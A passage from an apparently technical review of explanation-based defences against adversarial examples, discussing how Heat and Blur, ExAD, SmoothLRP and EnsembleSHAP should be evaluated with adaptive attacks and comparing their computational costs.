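Even a simple method can be hard to test correctly. The sharp cutoff in Heat and Blur has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack may fail for that reason alone and make the defence look stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that attacks can also contain bugs, and describes a multi-stage attack whose changes could grow to $k$ times the intended limit after $k$ stages. That bug would make a defence look weaker than it is.

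The defence in that study also had gradients that looked meaningful to people, but it had very little robustness. Likewise, a sensible-looking relevance map is no evidence that a defence will withstand attacks.

Simplicity also helps analysis only up to a point. The z+ rule fits on one line, but the map it produces depends on every layer of the classifier, and VGG19 has more than 140 million weights. Someone who fully understands the rule may still be unable to predict how a small change in the image will alter the map. For transformers, researchers have not even settled on the rules, as work by Bakish and colleagues on positional encoding showed.

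Simplicity makes a defence easier to test, but this helps only if someone tests it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which documents attacks on thirteen defences, argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation. Heat and Blur has not had one, although its simplicity should have made this fairly easy.

### What more computation buys

The table shows the estimated computation per input for several defences, measured in forward passes. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, and the estimates leave out small extras such as ExAD's detectors. The ExAD figure assumes 64 steps for integrated gradients.

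| Defence | Approximate cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Heat and Blur | 4 |
| SmoothLRP's variance test, 50 copies | 150 |
| ExAD, five explanation methods | 200 |
| Random-subset vote, usual setting for text | 1,000 |
| Random-subset vote, setting for certificates | 10,000 |

Integrated gradients accounts for more than 90% of ExAD's compute. It may not add enough protection to justify that, because the adaptive test suggests that it largely duplicates gradient times input. A detector that used only LRP and gradient times input would need about as much compute as five forward passes. Nobody has tested such a detector, but it might keep much of the protection, since it would still have one method from each of the two groups whose members failed together.

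Voting over random subsets takes far more computation, but the explanation accounts for little of it. In addition to the time for the vote, *EnsembleSHAP* takes about 0.03 seconds to compute the scores for a text and 0.19 to 0.36 seconds to compute a certificate.

More runs make the scores more precise. With 1,000 subsets that each keep 20% of the words, each word appears in about 200. If the classifier assigns the winning label to half of those, the estimated share has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With 10,000 subsets, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

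That may take too much computation for users of large models. The tests of *EnsembleSHAP* on long jailbreak prompts sent to GPT-3.5 Turbo used only 200 subsets and treated every ten words as one feature, to keep the computation manageable. Each feature appeared in about 40 subsets, which gives a standard error of about 8 points.

The extra computation produces a certificate that rules out every attack within its limits, however much computing power the attacker has. By contrast, an attacker can overcome ExAD by searching for longer, if a suitable image exists.

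### Adding further defences

A defence that takes as much computation as four forward passes leaves plenty of time for other checks. Scanning the restored pixels for unusual values, as Brama and Grinshpoun suggest, could catch an attacker who makes large changes to those pixels alone. It would probably miss changes of a few brightness steps, which leave each pixel with an ordinary value.

Every addition also brings new settings and another part to analyse. If the original defence was safer because it was simple, the extended one loses some of that benefit. An attacker who knows about the new check can include it in the loss, as Zhang and colleagues did with feature squeezing.

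*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore treats a modified defence as a new one that needs a new adaptive attack. A defender who adds a check to Heat and Blur cannot rely on tests of the original version and would have to attack the blur, the map and the new check together.
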